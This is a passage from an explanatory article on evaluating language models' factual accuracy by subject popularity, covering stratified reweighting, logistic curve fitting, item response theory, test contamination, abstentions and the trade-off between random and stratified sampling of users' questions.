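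Repetition is more useful when the stratum is very small. RiDiC's head stratum has only 20 disasters, but these are all the disasters that qualified, so there is no uncertainty from sampling disasters if the aim is to describe only those 20. NIST calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which covers a wider population of similar questions.

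### Reweighting the results

The mix of strata can matter more to an overall score than the choice of model. Consider again the model that gets 95% right in the head, 70% in the torso and 15% in the tail:

| Share of questions in head, torso and tail | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 87% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 34% |

The overall score is a weighted average:

A = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the accuracies in the three strata, and the weights w add up to 1. Because the tester has measured each stratum separately, anyone can change the weights without running the test again.

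In RiDiC, Wikipedia supported 58% of the small Llama model's statements about rivers in the head, 42% in the torso and 25% in the tail. The model's average was 31% on RiDiC's mix of rivers, but it would be 42% if the three tiers had equal weight. Each tier has the same number of page views in total, so 42% is roughly what users would get if they asked about rivers as often as Wikipedia's readers look them up. For a river drawn at random from those with suitable pages, the figure would probably be close to 25%, because most of them are in the tail.

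To find weights that reflect actual use, a tester can take a random sample of users' factual questions and sort them into the same strata. If 1,240 of 2,000 questions concern the head, 520 the torso and 240 the tail, the weights are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, and the model in the first example would score 79%. The tester doesn't need to know the answers to these questions, only how deep they are. The strata should be narrow, because users may ask mostly about the better-known subjects in each one.

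An average can also hide where a model has improved. *AFCS* (2026) tests a way of generating extra training text from individual facts. On PopQA, a model with 32 billion parameters gained 4.8 points more from this method than from a rival method, WRAP. The advantage was more than 7 points in each of the two bands of subjects with the fewest page views, but small for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. A test of mostly famous subjects would have missed most of this advantage.

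### Fitting a curve

The boundaries between strata are arbitrary, and a subject just above one may be almost as obscure as a subject just below it. A logistic curve avoids this by using the popularity of each subject. If x is the logarithm (base 10) of monthly page views, the probability of a correct answer is

p(x) = c + (u − c) / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

The lower limit c is the model's accuracy when it guesses about subjects it knows nothing about. The upper limit u may be below 100% because of careless errors or mistakes in the answer key. The midpoint m is the popularity at which accuracy is halfway between these limits, and k is the steepness of the curve. Li fits similar curves to show how accuracy in one tier rises with model size, while this curve shows how one model's accuracy changes across subjects.

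Suppose c is 5%, u is 95%, k is 1.5 and m is 3, which corresponds to 1,000 monthly views. The model gets 21% right for subjects with 100 views, 50% for those with 1,000 and 79% for those with 10,000. A second model with an m of 2 and the same other values would match these scores on subjects with a tenth as many views. This comparison is often easier to interpret than a difference in average scores.

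A statistics program can estimate the four values by finding the curve that makes the observed right and wrong replies most probable. It needs questions at both extremes to estimate c and u well. The tester should also plot the results for each stratum beside the curve, because this kind of curve can't show accuracy falling and then rising again, as it did for questions about capitals in EntityQuestions. The error rate among answers needs a separate curve, fitted only to the questions the model attempted.

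### What item response theory adds

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question from the replies instead of from page views. As Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, explain, its common two-parameter form gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. Longer versions of the formula add a lower limit on the chance to account for guessing and an upper limit for questions that even very able models miss.

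These estimates can't replace page views in the second step, because they have the same circularity as Li's tiers. Afterwards, a tester can use them to check how well popularity, attribute rarity and answer precision each predict a question's difficulty, and look closely at the exceptions. An obscure fact that every model gets right may be easy to guess, and if strong models miss a famous one, the answer key may be wrong.

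Land and Bikel used this second pattern to find wrong answer keys. They tested 114 models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and looked for questions on which more capable models agreed with the key less often. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, according to a check that relied on GPT-5.4. The method would probably work less well on the deepest questions, because it needs some models that know the right answer.

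Item response theory also helps when the tester can ask only a few questions. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), questions are most informative about a model when their difficulty is close to its ability. Li's tier 3 alone ranks models in nearly the same order as the whole test, with a rank correlation of 0.965. But choosing only such questions would remove the two ends of the reliability curve, so this method is better for ranking models than for measuring how their reliability changes with depth.

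The basic statistical model assumes that a single ability explains how well a language model does on every question. *Zipbench* (2026) reports that, on each of four benchmarks, a single ranking of questions by difficulty fits the replies of 20 language models. The assumption is less certain for rare facts. A language model trained on more Chinese text might answer questions about Chinese rivers better than a generally stronger one, and the tester would then have to estimate separate abilities.

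The method also assumes that, once the tester accounts for the model's ability, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this can fail even if a model answers each question in a separate conversation, because both questions may depend on a common factor. In the grid, the model might have learned both the designer and the opening year of a bridge from a single article.

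Results from related models also shouldn't count as independent. Li found that on rare facts that both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. The median for pairs of models from different developers was zero. To limit this problem, Land and Bikel left out models whose results were too similar to another model's.

### Private questions, new versions and abstentions

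If developers train a model on the test questions, its curve will look flatter even though the model has not improved on rare facts in general. Li recommends keeping the questions private, although the same paper announces the release of the full set. Li's other safeguard is to draw new questions about different subjects, which the program can do in a few hours, though people would need longer to check the answer keys.

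In July 2026, NIST announced a testing program that runs models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that experts can contribute their own datasets and see how leading models do on them. This would suit questions from specialists, but the first tasks involve image analysis, not factual recall.

Each new version of a test should keep the same population, measures and boundaries between strata. Running some models on both versions shows whether the new questions are harder. The tester should also record when they collected the page views, because an event such as a collapse can quickly make an obscure bridge famous.

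Abstentions need to be plotted separately, because models differ most in how they handle questions they can't answer. Li found that when Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer a question in tiers 5 to 7 correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89–97% of the time and abstained the rest of the time. Claude models gave a wrong answer in 11% of such cases on average. Asking each question twice, once allowing the model to abstain and once requesting its best guess, would separate what a cautious model can recall from what it answers when allowed to abstain.

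### The case for a random sample of users' questions

A simpler test would check the answers to a random sample of the questions people ask. The sample would match the mix of depths in real use without weighting, and it would include kinds of questions the tester hadn't thought of. This is the most direct way for a company to measure how often its chatbot currently gives users wrong answers.

The weakness of a random sample is that it contains few deep questions. Suppose that 80% of users' questions are about the head, 15% the torso and 5% the tail, and that the model again gets 95%, 70% and 15% right. The table compares a random sample of 600 questions with a sample of 200 from each stratum, reweighted to match actual use.

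| | Random sample | Equal strata |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the tail | 30 | 200 |
| Margin of error, overall accuracy | ±2.7 points | ±2.6 points |
| Margin of error, tail accuracy | ±13 points | ±5 points |

The two designs estimate overall accuracy about equally well, but the stratified design estimates accuracy in the tail much better. This comparison assumes the tester knows the weights exactly. Errors in the weights would make the stratified estimate of overall accuracy worse.

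A random sample is also representative only if the tester can check every answer. Dropping questions whose answers nobody can verify would remove many of the deep ones and make the model look more reliable than it is. The mix of questions will also change as people learn what a chatbot can do and ask it harder things. A tester with stratified results can reweight them to match the new mix, while one whose random sample contains 30 tail questions would have to collect more.

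The stratified test is therefore better for measuring depth, but it still needs a random sample of users' questions to set its weights. Questions in that sample that fit none of the strata would show which kinds of facts the test has left out.
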